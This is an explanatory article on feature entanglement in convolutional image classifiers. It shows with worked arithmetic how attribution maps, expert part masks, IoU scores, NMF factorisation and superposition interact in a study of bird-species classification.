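# Feature entanglement in neural networks: why one visual part may be split or merged in attribution analyses

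## What are features, units, attribution maps and expert masks?

Feature entanglement is a mismatch between the parts of an object that people name and the components a neural network uses to represent it. For example, a field guide may tell birdwatchers to check a sparrow's crown and beak. A network trained to classify bird photographs usually gets only the photographs and species names, so it doesn't have to represent the crown and beak separately, or the crown as a single feature. It may use several components to represent the crown, or one component to represent both the crown and the beak.

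The mismatch makes it harder to check a network against expert knowledge. Researchers compute a map of the pixels that contributed to the network's answer and score how well it matches a hand-drawn outline of the part an expert would look at. A low score can mean that the network used the wrong pixels. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Less Is More*, a study of bird classification, that the score also drops when the network uses the right pixels but groups them differently from the expert.

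### Layers and units

A network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional network, the classic design for image classification, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. At every position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the values under it, and the layer applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that sets negative values to zero. The results, called the layer's activations, form a block with a height, a width and a depth of one channel per filter.

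A unit is one channel of such a layer. Older papers call it a filter, and others call it a neuron or a channel. ResNet-34, the network in the bird study, has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels, each unit produces a grid of 14 by 14 activations. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, though the earlier layers also bring in information from a wider area around the square. This grid, called the unit's activation map, shows where in the image the unit responds and how strongly.

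### Features as directions

One can also take all units at one position, rather than one unit at all positions. In ResNet-34 this gives a vector, a list of 512 numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each unit. This space is the layer's activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, which may or may not coincide with the axis of a unit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines features so that a layer's activation vector is a sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect features to lie along directions. The next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. The feature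 can still be a complicated function of the pixels.

A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting features to properties that people can understand would exclude useful properties that networks learn but nobody has named. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that would reliably have its own unit in a sufficiently large network, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. None of these definitions requires a feature to match a part named in a field guide.

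A layer with only two units is enough to see how features and units can come apart. Suppose that a crown at some position adds (2, 1) to the activation vector there, and a beak adds (1, 2). Both units respond to both parts, so neither identifies a crown by itself. A combination of the two does:

crown = ⅔ × unit 1 − ⅓ × unit 2

This gives 1 for a crown alone, 0 for a beak alone, and 1 when both are present and the activations are (3, 3). Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which one can read it. Here the crown's writing direction is (2, 1) and its reading direction is (⅔, −⅓). They differ because the reading direction has to cancel the beak's contribution. With two features in two dimensions, the cancellation is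 exact. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the cancellation can't be exact for every feature at once.

### Linear probes

These directions aren't known in advance, but a linear probe can find a reading direction from examples. Without changing the network, the researcher runs labelled images through it, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this by averaging each unit's activation over the image, multiplying each average by a learned weight, and converting the sum, plus a constant, into a probability that the image contains a given concept. They also trained probes that could use only one unit or a small subset. If the full probe does much better than the best single unit, that unit captures only part of the layer's information about the concept.

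A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Doumanoglou and colleagues shift the activations along the writing direction and measure how the prediction changes. A probe may also fail to isolate a single part. Most photographs that show a bird's crown also show its beak, so a probe trained on whole-image labels for "crown" might learn to detect heads and still score well.

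### Attribution maps

An attribution map is an image-shaped map of how much each pixel contributed to an output of the network, such as the score for "white-crowned sparrow". The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, where the output is a sum of activations multiplied by weights. The contribution of input *i* is then

contribution*ᵢ* = activation*ᵢ* × weight*ᵢ*

Suppose a crown detector has activation 3 and weight 2, and a beak detector has activation 4 and weight 0.5. The crown contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the score and the beak contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The crown therefore accounts for three quarters of the total score of 8, even though the beak detector is more active. An activation map is a poor substitute for an attribution map because it leaves out the weights.

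A deep network has no single weight between a pixel and the output. One established method, layer-wise relevance propagation, repeats the linear calculation backwards. It divides the output score among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among that unit's own inputs, and so on back to the pixels. Other methods use gradients, or change parts of the image and record the effect. These methods produce different maps because they follow different rules, so a map always reflects the chosen method as well as the network.

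A map of the output combines everything that contributed to it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body. The ordinary map highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the plumage contributed. Their method produces a map for one unit at a time. As it traces the output back through a chosen layer, it sets the shares of all other units in that layer to zero, so everything that reaches the pixels has passed through the selected unit. For the flicker, the maps for units they labelled "red spot" and "black eyes" highlighted the head, and the maps for two "dots" units highlighted the torso.

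The researchers acknowledged that the labels came from their own reading of example images. They also assumed, for simplicity, that each channel holds exactly one concept. If that assumption is false, the calculation still runs, but its result can't be read as the map of a single concept. In the two-unit layer above, a map conditioned on unit 1 would cover both the crown and the beak if both contributed to the output through that unit. Conditioning on a unit therefore isolates a part only if the unit already isolates it.

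### Expert masks and overlap scores

An expert mask is a hand-drawn outline of a part that an expert source names as diagnostic. For the bird study, Kondapaneni and colleagues took the distinguishing marks of five species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online identification guide. They hired an annotator to outline two to four of these marks per species, pixel by pixel, in 300 photographs, and said not to guess when a part wasn't clearly visible. The masks record where each part is and also determine what counts as one part. For example, the guide's description of a bird determines whether the dark and light stripes on its crown belong in one mask or several.

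A mask marks each pixel as inside or outside, whereas an attribution map has graded values. Researchers therefore choose a threshold and keep the pixels above it. Call the resulting region A and the mask M. Three ratios describe how well they agree:

- Precision is the area that A and M share, divided by the area of A: how much of the highlighted region lies on the part.
- Recall is the shared area divided by the area of M: how much of the part the region covers.
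- Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area that A and M cover together.

If the crown mask has 300 pixels, the highlighted region has 400, and the two share 200, then precision is 0.5, recall is about 0.67, and IoU is 200 / 500 = 0.4. IoU is never higher than precision or recall. IoU alone can't be used to tell whether the region extends beyond the part or misses some of it.

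The same ratios can be computed for activation maps. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image, kept the places where the activation was among the unit's top 0.5 per cent over the whole data set, and computed the IoU with outlines of named objects, parts, materials and colours. They divided the total intersection over all images by the total union, whereas Kondapaneni and colleagues computed the IoU for each photograph and averaged the results. Pooling gives more weight to images with large outlines, so IoU values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

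### Splits and mergers

The white-crowned sparrow has a black-striped crown and an orange beak, which the bird study treats as two separate parts. A split occurs when several units, features or maps represent one named part. For example, one unit might respond to the front of the crown and another to the back. A merger occurs when one unit, feature or map represents several named parts, such as a unit that responds to both the crown and the beak. Kondapaneni and colleagues report that their maps merge these two parts.

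Splitting and merging can occur together, and whether they occur can depend on whether one looks at units or features. In the two-unit example, the crown and beak are merged because each unit represents both parts, and they are also split because each part is represented across both units. But each part has its own direction, so neither is split or merged at the level of features.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, measure mergers and splits separately. They train a probe to predict known properties of an image from a network's code, a list of numbers comparable to the activations of a set of units. They then calculate each number's share in each prediction. Their "disentanglement" score is 1 if every number serves only one property and 0 if every number serves all properties equally, so mergers lower it. "Completeness" is 1 if a single number suffices for each property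 and 0 if all numbers contribute equally, so splits lower it. With the reading weights of the two-unit example, the shares are two thirds and one third, and both scores are about 0.08, although the probe makes no mistakes. Eastwood and colleagues describe the extreme case, an even linear mixture, where disentanglement is 0 but a linear probe still recovers every property perfectly.

People who read a low overlap score as a failure of the network assume, often without saying so, that one named part corresponds to one unit, one feature and one map. Each of these correspondences can fail on its own. A crown may have its own direction but no unit of its own, as in the example. It may also have its own unit but end up in a map that covers half the head because of how the method distributes contributions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions,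 remove the need for a dedicated unit, but a match with an expert's part still requires a dedicated feature.

### "Entangled" and "disentangled"

The literature has no common vocabulary for these concepts. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Higgins, Amos and colleagues observed that there was no generally agreed definition of disentangling and proposed a formal one. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still found no widely accepted definition. One of the most cited definitions requires that a change in one dimension of the representation correspond to a change in only one underlying factor.

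In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation "fractured" when one concept is split across disconnected parts of a network. They reserve "entangled" for things that should be independent but influence each other, as when neurons that change the hair colour in a generated picture also change the foliage behind it.

| Authors | Term | Meaning | Equivalent |
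|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | disentangled | a unit matches a single named concept | no merger in that unit |
| Eastwood and colleagues | disentangled | each number in the code serves one property | no merger; splits count under "completeness" |
| Kumar and colleagues | fractured | separate pieces do the work of one concept | split |
| Kumar and colleagues | entangled | independent things affect each other | close to merger |
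| Kondapaneni and colleagues | entangled | one map covers several expert parts | merger |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | disentangled | several maps divide one expert part | split |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because Bau and colleagues use "disentangled" as praise, while in the bird study it names a problem that lowers the score.

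## How does a split or a merger lower a part's overlap score?

A split lowers the overlap score (IoU) because each map covers only a piece of the mask, and a merger lowers it because the map also covers pixels outside the mask. Kondapaneni and colleagues found an example of each in a network that classifies birds, and explained in words why IoU falls. A short calculation gives the size of the loss. A small part can lose almost its whole score in a merger, but a part never loses more than half in a clean two-way split.

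### The arithmetic

Let *m* be the area of the mask. Suppose the highlighted region covers a share *p* of the mask, plus some area outside it that equals *q* times the area of the mask. The region and the mask then share *pm* pixels and together cover *m* + *qm* pixels. The area *m* cancels, which leaves

IoU = *p* / (1 + *q*)

Recall is simply *p*, and precision is *p* / (*p* + *q*).

In a pure split, *q* is 0 and IoU equals *p*. If an expert's mask contains two equal wing stripes and two maps each cover a different stripe, each map scores 0.5, although together they cover the mask exactly. With *n* equal pieces, each map scores 1/*n*.

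In a pure merger, *p* is 1 and IoU equals 1 / (1 + *q*). If a map covers a crown of 300 pixels and a beak of 100, *q* is 100/300 for the crown and 300/100 for the beak, so their IoUs are 0.75 and 0.25. Each score is the part's share of the merged region, so the two always add up to 1 and the smaller part loses more. A yellow eye spot of 20 pixels inside a map of the whole 1,000-pixel head scores 0.02, almost the same as a complete miss.

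| Mask | What the map covers | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two equal stripes | one stripe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| crown (300 pixels) | crown and beak | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| beak (100 pixels) | crown and beak | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| crown | half the crown, and the beak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| crown | crown and 100 pixels of sky | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| crown | a branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision and recall largely distinguish these cases. A split gives high precision and low recall, while a merger gives low precision and high recall. But a blurred map can score the same as a merger, as the row with the sky shows. Telling these two apart requires checking whether the area outside the part falls on another named part. A map of half a crown is also ambiguous, because it may be one piece of a split or the network may use only that half. Another map that covers the missing half would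 suggest a split.

The threshold also affects the overlap score. Suppose a merged map has the value 200 on the crown and 100 on the beak. A threshold of 150 removes the beak and raises the crown's score from 0.75 to 1. No threshold isolates the beak, because any threshold that keeps the beak also keeps the crown. A well-chosen threshold can therefore hide a merger when scoring the part with the stronger attribution, but the weaker part's score stays low.

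Joining maps repairs a split. The union of the two stripe maps covers the whole mask and scores 1. Joining can't repair a merger, because a union only adds area, so the beak stays in the crown's map. If a second map adds a share *p*₂ of the mask and an area *q*₂ outside it, with no overlap with the first map, joining raises the IoU exactly when *p*₂/*q*₂ is greater than the first map's IoU. If the first map covers half the mask and no background, and the second covers the other half plus an equal area of background, the union scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67, up from 0.5. But with thousands of small maps to choose from, one could assemble almost any mask, so a high joined score means little unless the number of maps is limited. The same problem arises when researchers match several latents of a sparse autoencoder to one part.

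### The photographs and the network

The bird study uses images from CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose five species that people often confuse, according to the nature-observation website iNaturalist, and used 60 photographs of each. CUB already has labels for general parts such as the beak, but these aren't enough to tell very similar species apart, so the researchers commissioned new masks. They checked and accepted the finished masks before running any attribution method against them, so they could not have adjusted the outlines to suit their own method.

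The marks differ greatly in size and kind:

| Species | Annotated parts |
|---|---|
| Bohemian waxwing | red undertail feathers, white wing stripes, grey belly |
| Cedar waxwing | white undertail, yellow belly |
| Song sparrow | reddish-brown striped head, stripes that meet on the chest, whitish moustache stripe |
| White-crowned sparrow | black-striped head, brown-striped head of juveniles, orange-pink beak, peaked head shape |
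| White-throated sparrow | black-striped head, brown-striped head of juveniles, white throat patch, yellow eye spot |

Some of these masks are bound to overlap. The peaked shape of a white-crowned sparrow's head and the black stripes on it cover much of the same area, so a map that fits one will partly fit the other, regardless of how the network represents them.

The researchers trained the network, a ResNet-34, on 70 per cent of the photographs in CUB, with only species names as labels. It classified about 82 per cent of the test photographs correctly over all 200 species. For the five chosen species, accuracy ranged from 77 per cent for the song sparrow to 100 per cent for the cedar waxwing and the white-crowned sparrow, so the network must have used something in the pictures that distinguishes these birds.

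### One map for each unit

Kondapaneni and colleagues began with Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that produced the separate "red spot" and "dots" maps for the northern flicker. It uses the proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the notation of Achtibat and colleagues, *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of a lower unit *i* to a higher unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of all such contributions. If *R*ⱼ is the relevance that has reached unit *j*, then unit *i* receives from it

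*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Suppose unit *j* has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two lower units. The first lower unit gets three quarters of the relevance, 4.5, and the second gets 1.5. To make a map for the first unit, the method sets the 1.5 to zero and passes only the 4.5 on towards the pixels. Since the rule passes on all the relevance that arrives, the map's pixel values add up to 4.5. This sum therefore measures how much the unit contributed to the answer, and one can rank units by it.

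Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such maps help people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, then asked 25 participants per explanation method whether the border had influenced the prediction. Participants who saw maps for single units alongside example images recognised the influence in 89 per cent of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73 per cent of the others. The figures for Grad-CAM, a common method that gives one map per prediction, were 75 and 53 per cent. But participants rated the unit maps as the least clear of the explanations, and the researchers suspected that the amount of information overwhelmed some of them.

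Kondapaneni and colleagues took units from all layers of a ResNet-34, which gives about 8,000 maps for a single photograph. Many of these maps are near-duplicates, but two units that respond to the same thing can still have different functions. In another network, Achtibat and colleagues examined four units that all responded to buttons or keys. For photographs of remote controls, the two units for round buttons received positive relevance and a unit for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For laptops, the signs were nearly reversed. An annotator would outline "the buttons" with one mask. Joining the unit maps would fit that mask better, but would hide a distinction that the network uses.

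### From 300 maps to ten

Kondapaneni and colleagues first kept only the 300 units with the highest average relevance for the species, because processing all 8,000 maps would have taken too much computation. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to condense each photograph's 300 maps into ten, a number they chose so that a person could take them in.

The method starts by writing each map as one long row of numbers, so a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels gives rows of 200,704 values. Stacked on top of each other, the 300 rows form a matrix *X*. NMF looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

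*X* ≈ *W* × *H*

Here *H* has ten rows, and each row, folded back into the shape of the photograph, is one of the ten new maps. *W* has 300 rows of ten weights, which specify how to rebuild each unit's map as a sum of the new maps. All entries of *W* and *H* must be zero or positive, so one component can't cancel what another adds, and the components therefore often resemble parts of the picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares NMF with two alternatives on image networks and finds NMF's components particularly easy to interpret, although principal component analysis (PCA), which permits negative numbers, reconstructs the data more accurately. Excluding negative numbers also means that evidence against a species, such as the keyboard unit's evidence against a remote control, can't enter the factorisation as negative values.

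Kondapaneni and colleagues contrast their approach with deep feature factorisation, an earlier method that applies NMF to the activations of a late layer for many images at once and finds coarse parts, such as heads and torsos, that recur across people. They apply NMF to attribution maps instead, separately for each photograph. The factorisation therefore cannot use evidence from other photographs that, for example, the beak can be visible while the crown is not.

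### Scoring the best of many maps

For each part in each photograph, Kondapaneni and colleagues computed the IoU of its mask with every available map and kept the highest value. They then averaged these values over the photographs of the species. Written as a formula, the score of a part *f* at threshold *t* is

score(*f*) = average over photographs of max over maps *a* of IoU(*a* > *t*, mask of *f*)

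The formula in the paper also uses the best threshold for each photograph, but the appendix lists a single threshold per method and species, chosen on held-out photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, these thresholds were 25 or 50 for the ten factorised maps and between 50 and 200 for the three class-activation methods listed there.

Because the maximum is taken for each part separately, one merged map can be the best match for both the crown and the beak. For a split part, only the better of its pieces counts. The maximum also favours methods that offer more maps, since another map can raise the best score but never lower it. At the same threshold, 300 unit maps can't do worse than the top ten of them, whatever the network has learned. Suppose each map independently had a 2 per cent chance of overlapping a mask well. The chance of at least one good match would be 18 per cent with ten maps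 and 99.8 per cent with 300. Real maps are far from independent, so the true advantage is smaller, but it exists. The researchers also expected more maps to raise the score.

The results fit this expectation. The 300 unit maps had the highest average IoU, the ten factorised maps came second, and the maps of the ten most relevant units were clearly worse for every species and every part. The ten factorised maps also beat the class-activation methods, even though those methods had several times as many maps, one per convolutional layer. Kondapaneni and colleagues report the averages only in plots, but the axis for the overall averages ends at about 0.3, so even the best method was far from reproducing the experts' masks.

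Both sets contain ten maps, but the comparison favours the factorised maps, which drew on 300 units and were fitted afresh to each photograph. The ten top units were the same for the whole species, and their maps tended to highlight the same place. When the researchers ran NMF on smaller sets of unit maps, from 300 down to 10, and still asked for ten components, the scores fell for every species. Much of the gain over the ten top units may therefore come from access to more varied units. A stricter comparison would use ten units picked so that their maps differ.

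For two parts, the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and the brown-striped head of young white-crowned sparrows, the best of the ten factorised maps scored higher than any of the 300 unit maps. Best-of-many scoring can't explain this, since it favours the larger set. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that NMF may have joined or separated features. The belly is large, so it was probably split across units that each covered a portion of it, and a factorised map added the portions together. Another possibility is that unit maps are speckled and a weighted sum fills in the gaps.

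### The divided stripes and the merged beak

To find out what the ten maps represent across photographs, Kondapaneni and colleagues had to compare maps of birds in different poses. A map of a wing on the left of one photograph doesn't overlap with a map of a wing on the right of another, so they described each factorised map by its similarity to each of the 300 unit maps of the same photograph. Two maps that resemble the maps of the same units get similar lists of 300 numbers, wherever the bird is standing. Sixty photographs give 600 lists, and a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups nearby lists and discards outliers. The paper reports at most seven clusters per species in the main text and four to ten in the appendix.

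One or two clusters per species matched an annotated part well. One matched the cedar waxwing's yellow belly, and another matched the white-throated sparrow's black head stripes. Other clusters matched none of the masks but still made sense. One covered the white-throated sparrow's white wing bars, which the identification guide describes, and would have counted as a success if the annotator had outlined them. Another covered the thin branches on which, according to the guide, cedar waxwings perch to reach fruit.

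The expert's mask for the Bohemian waxwing's "white wing stripes" includes two separate stripes, but the method split them into two maps. Each map covers only one stripe, which lowers its IoU with the full mask. An annotator who had drawn one mask per stripe would have recorded two matches.

The split probably explains less than half of the loss in score, and the area highlighted outside the mask explains more. In the cluster scores of Kondapaneni and colleagues, the colour scale for this species ends at about 0.16, whereas a clean and even split would give 0.5. If a map covers half the mask and has an IoU of 0.16, then 1 + *q* is about 3.1, so the map also highlights an outside area about twice the size of the mask. Joining the two stripe maps would then raise the score to about 0.32 if they share the same outside area, but only to about 0.19 if they don't. This estimate is rough because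 it treats an average over many photographs as if it were one map.

A thin shape is more likely to get a low overlap score. A wing stripe 60 pixels long and 10 wide has an area of 600 pixels. A map that extends 5 pixels too far on every side covers 70 by 20 pixels, or 1,400, and scores 0.43. The same error around a belly of 100 by 100 pixels gives a score of 0.83. Equally precise maps of a wing stripe and a belly can therefore get very different scores.

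The merger appeared in the white-crowned sparrow, where one cluster matched both the black-striped crown and the orange beak. In a grid of average IoU values between clusters and masks, a cluster that fits two parts has raised values in two columns. This is weak evidence on its own, because a cluster containing some maps of beaks and some maps of crowns would produce the same averages without a single merged map. The claim rests mainly on a set of example maps, which the researchers present as consistently covering both parts. The paper does not report how many maps in the cluster cover both.

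The white undertail of the cedar waxwing is harder to interpret. Its IoU was low for every method, including all 300 unit maps, and Kondapaneni and colleagues took this as a sign that the network doesn't detect it. They may well be right, since the network recognised every cedar waxwing in the test set and may have needed only the yellow belly to do so. But a merger would also produce a low IoU if the undertail was small compared with the merged region. An undertail of 50 pixels inside a 1,000-pixel map of belly and tail has an IoU of 0.05 and a recall of 1. The researchers mention this possibility in the same passage, for the group of low-scoring parts that includes the undertail. Recall would help to decide between the two explanations, since it is near 0 for a part that no map covers and near 1 for a merged part.

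### Splits and mergers from the factorisation

Both examples come from the factorised maps, so NMF could have produced either one. A picture with only two regions can show how.

Suppose one unit has relevance 4 on the crown and 1 on the beak, and another has 1 on the crown and 4 on the beak. With only one component, NMF's best squared-error fit has equal values on the crown and the beak. It merges the two parts because one component cannot separate them.

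Suppose every unit responds to both wing stripes in the same proportion. One unit has relevance 3 on the front stripe and 2 on the back stripe, and another has 6 and 4. A single component, (3, 2), reproduces both maps exactly. With two components, NMF may return (3, 0) and (0, 2), which also reproduce both maps exactly. The result looks like a split, although no unit treats the stripes separately.

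Such ambiguity also occurs in practice. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, applied NMF to Swimmer, a set of 256 simple drawings. Each drawing has the same backbone and four limbs, and each limb can take four positions. Seventeen components, one for the backbone and one for each of the sixteen limb positions, reproduce the drawings exactly. With 16 or 17 components, however, NMF split the backbone, which any person would see as one part, and merged its pieces with the sixteen limbs. The random starting values determined how much of the backbone each limb received.

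*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) gives conditions under which this can't happen. Each part needs some pixels of its own, and the data must contain the parts in all combinations. Geometrically, some data points must lie on the boundary of the non-negative space, where some coordinates are zero. The first example above doesn't meet this condition. With two components, NMF could return either the crown and the beak separately or the two mixed maps (4, 1) and (1, 4), since both solutions are exact. If the example also had one unit that responded only to the crown and one that responded only to the beak, the separate solution would be the only exact one. In the bird study, the data points are the unit maps of one photograph, so whether NMF can separate the beak from the crown depends on whether some of the 300 units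 cover one without the other.

Choosing a suitable number of components also helps. Khalafyan and colleagues estimated that 26 and 30 components suited two collections of face photographs, and found that with numbers close to these, the components hardly depended on the starting values or on added noise. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten because people can hold only a few things in mind, a limit unrelated to how many distinct regions the unit maps contain.

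They also tested other numbers of components, from 3 to 250. For most species, the match with the experts' masks improved up to about 25 components and then declined. The match can decline because adding a component in NMF can change all the existing ones, as *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), a statistical study of library visits, points out when explaining its choice of three components. A map that fits the crown at 25 components may therefore break into fragments at 100. In PCA, going from ten components to eleven leaves the first ten unchanged. If NMF also kept the old components, best-of-many scoring alone would produce a steady rise.

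The rise and fall is therefore consistent with too few components merging parts and too many splitting them. The decline may also occur because Kondapaneni and colleagues stopped every run after at most 200 iterations, and a factorisation with 250 components has far more numbers to fit in that time than one with ten.

*FACE* (2025), which applies NMF to the activations of a ResNet-34, also reports a change at 25 components, but its scores measure how the network's confidence changes when one adds or removes components. On two large collections of everyday photographs, these scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 components and then levelled off, with no decline up to 50. The difference from the overlap scores would make sense if extra components mostly split parts. Two components that divide a crown between them still carry the same information, so a confidence score drops little, while the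 overlap with a mask of the whole crown falls. Both turning points probably lie near 25 by coincidence, since the data and measures differ.

It is therefore unclear whether the white-crowned sparrow's beak and crown would still be merged at 25 components. The main results use a number of components on the side of the peak where one would expect NMF to merge parts. Kondapaneni and colleagues have published a 24-gigabyte archive of their explanations, so others can look for unit maps that cover only the beak.

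Kondapaneni and colleagues also did not test for superposition. Under superposition, the crown and the beak might share units and so appear together in the maps. They would also appear together if the network had learned a single feature for the whole head's pattern, and then there would be no separate beak feature to recover.

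## Why would a network spread one part over several units, or join two parts?

A network may mix the parts of a bird because its features lie at an angle to its units (a distributed code), because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), or because the parts occur together so reliably that training never separates them (correlation). All three can produce the same attribution map, such as one that covers both the beak and the crown of a white-crowned sparrow, but they differ in what the network has learned. In a distributed code, each part has its own feature, and a weighted sum of units recovers it exactly. Under superposition, each part can have its own feature, but the features interfere with each other. With correlated parts, the network may have only one feature for both.

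### Features at an angle to the units

Suppose a layer has two units. A crown adds (0.8, 0.6) to their activations, and a beak adds (0.6, −0.8). If *c* is the strength of the crown and *b* the strength of the beak, then

unit 1 = 0.8*c* + 0.6*b*

unit 2 = 0.6*c* − 0.8*b*

Both units respond to both parts, so each part is split and each unit is a merger. But the two directions are orthogonal, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and a linear probe separates the parts perfectly:

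*c* = 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2

*b* = 0.6 × unit 1 − 0.8 × unit 2

Each reading direction is the same as its writing direction. They differed in the earlier example with (2, 1) and (1, 2) because those two directions overlapped.

Attribution maps for single units still mix the parts. Suppose the score for a species is *c* + *b*, and both parts have strength 1. The score then gives unit 1 a weight of 1.4 and unit 2 a weight of −0.2, and the contributions are:

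| | Crown | Beak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| Unit 2 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Both units | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Unit 1 accounts for 98 per cent of the score, and its map covers the crown and the beak. Someone who looked only at this map would conclude that the network doesn't distinguish the two. Tracing the score through the crown's direction instead of a unit would give a map of the crown alone.

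Elhage and colleagues explain when to expect such codes. If nothing in a layer treats the units individually, one can rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's outputs. Training therefore doesn't favour features that line up with units. Most layers of a convolutional network, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This makes features more likely to line up with units, though Elhage and colleagues stress that they don't always do so.

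The ReLU also limits which distributed codes are possible. Two lists of non-negative numbers are orthogonal only if no unit is positive in both, so features that only add activation can't share a unit and stay orthogonal after a ReLU. The beak in the example could still lower unit 2 if that unit were already active for another reason. Otherwise, features that share a unit have overlapping directions, like (2, 1) and (1, 2), which a probe can still separate if there are enough dimensions.

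Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets rotated codes aside as trivial because a rotation doesn't change the geometry of the features. That is reasonable when studying directions, but a rotation alone is enough to split or merge parts in an analysis that computes one attribution map per unit.

### More features than dimensions

Adding the yellow eye spot of a white-throated sparrow as a third feature means that at least two of the three features must overlap, because two dimensions have room for only two orthogonal directions. The most even arrangement places the directions 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an inner product of −0.5.

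If only the crown is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1 for the crown and −0.5 for each of the others. These −0.5 values are interference. A ReLU turns them into zeros, so the layer recovers all three features correctly. If the crown and the beak are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions add up to zero, so each reads 0, just as if none were present.

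The losses can also be uneven. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the same triangle with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the readings are 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, one feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

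Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Olah describes this as a competition between superposition and composition, the use of independent features in combination. For example, four shapes in four colours make sixteen coloured shapes. A layer can represent these with sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, with eight units, combining one for colour and one for shape, or with four on-off units, giving each coloured shape one of the 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The last code needs the fewest units, but it can't represent two items at once, because their patterns would combine into one. The parts of a bird appear together, so a code for them must allow at least some combinations.

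The sixteen-unit code also suggests that a linear probe can succeed even when a network has no feature for what the probe detects. A probe for "red" works perfectly on this code by adding up the units for red shapes, but Olah argues that the code shouldn't be said to have a feature for red. Similarly, a network could have one unit for the whole head of each sparrow species and no feature for crowns. A probe for "black-striped crown" would still succeed by adding the units for the white-crowned and the white-throated sparrow.

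### The toy model

To find out when training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of *n* numbers, each of which stands for one feature. Every feature is absent (0) with a probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

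*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The columns of the matrix *W* are the directions of the features, and *b* is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance *I*ᵢ:

loss = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The importance represents how useful a feature is for the task. In a bird classifier, a mark that distinguishes many species would have high importance, and one that helps with a single rare case would have low importance.

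With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never used superposition, however sparse the features were. With 20 features in five dimensions, that version represented only the five most important ones.

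The ReLU makes the difference because it changes the cost of interference. If only feature *i* is present, at full strength, the error that it causes in another feature *j* is

without the ReLU: *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

with the ReLU: *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

Without the ReLU, every overlap between directions causes error. The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps, and a negative bias can also remove it from small positive ones. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes this interference, but it also lowers the reading of a feature that is present from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions compensated for this in the trained networks.

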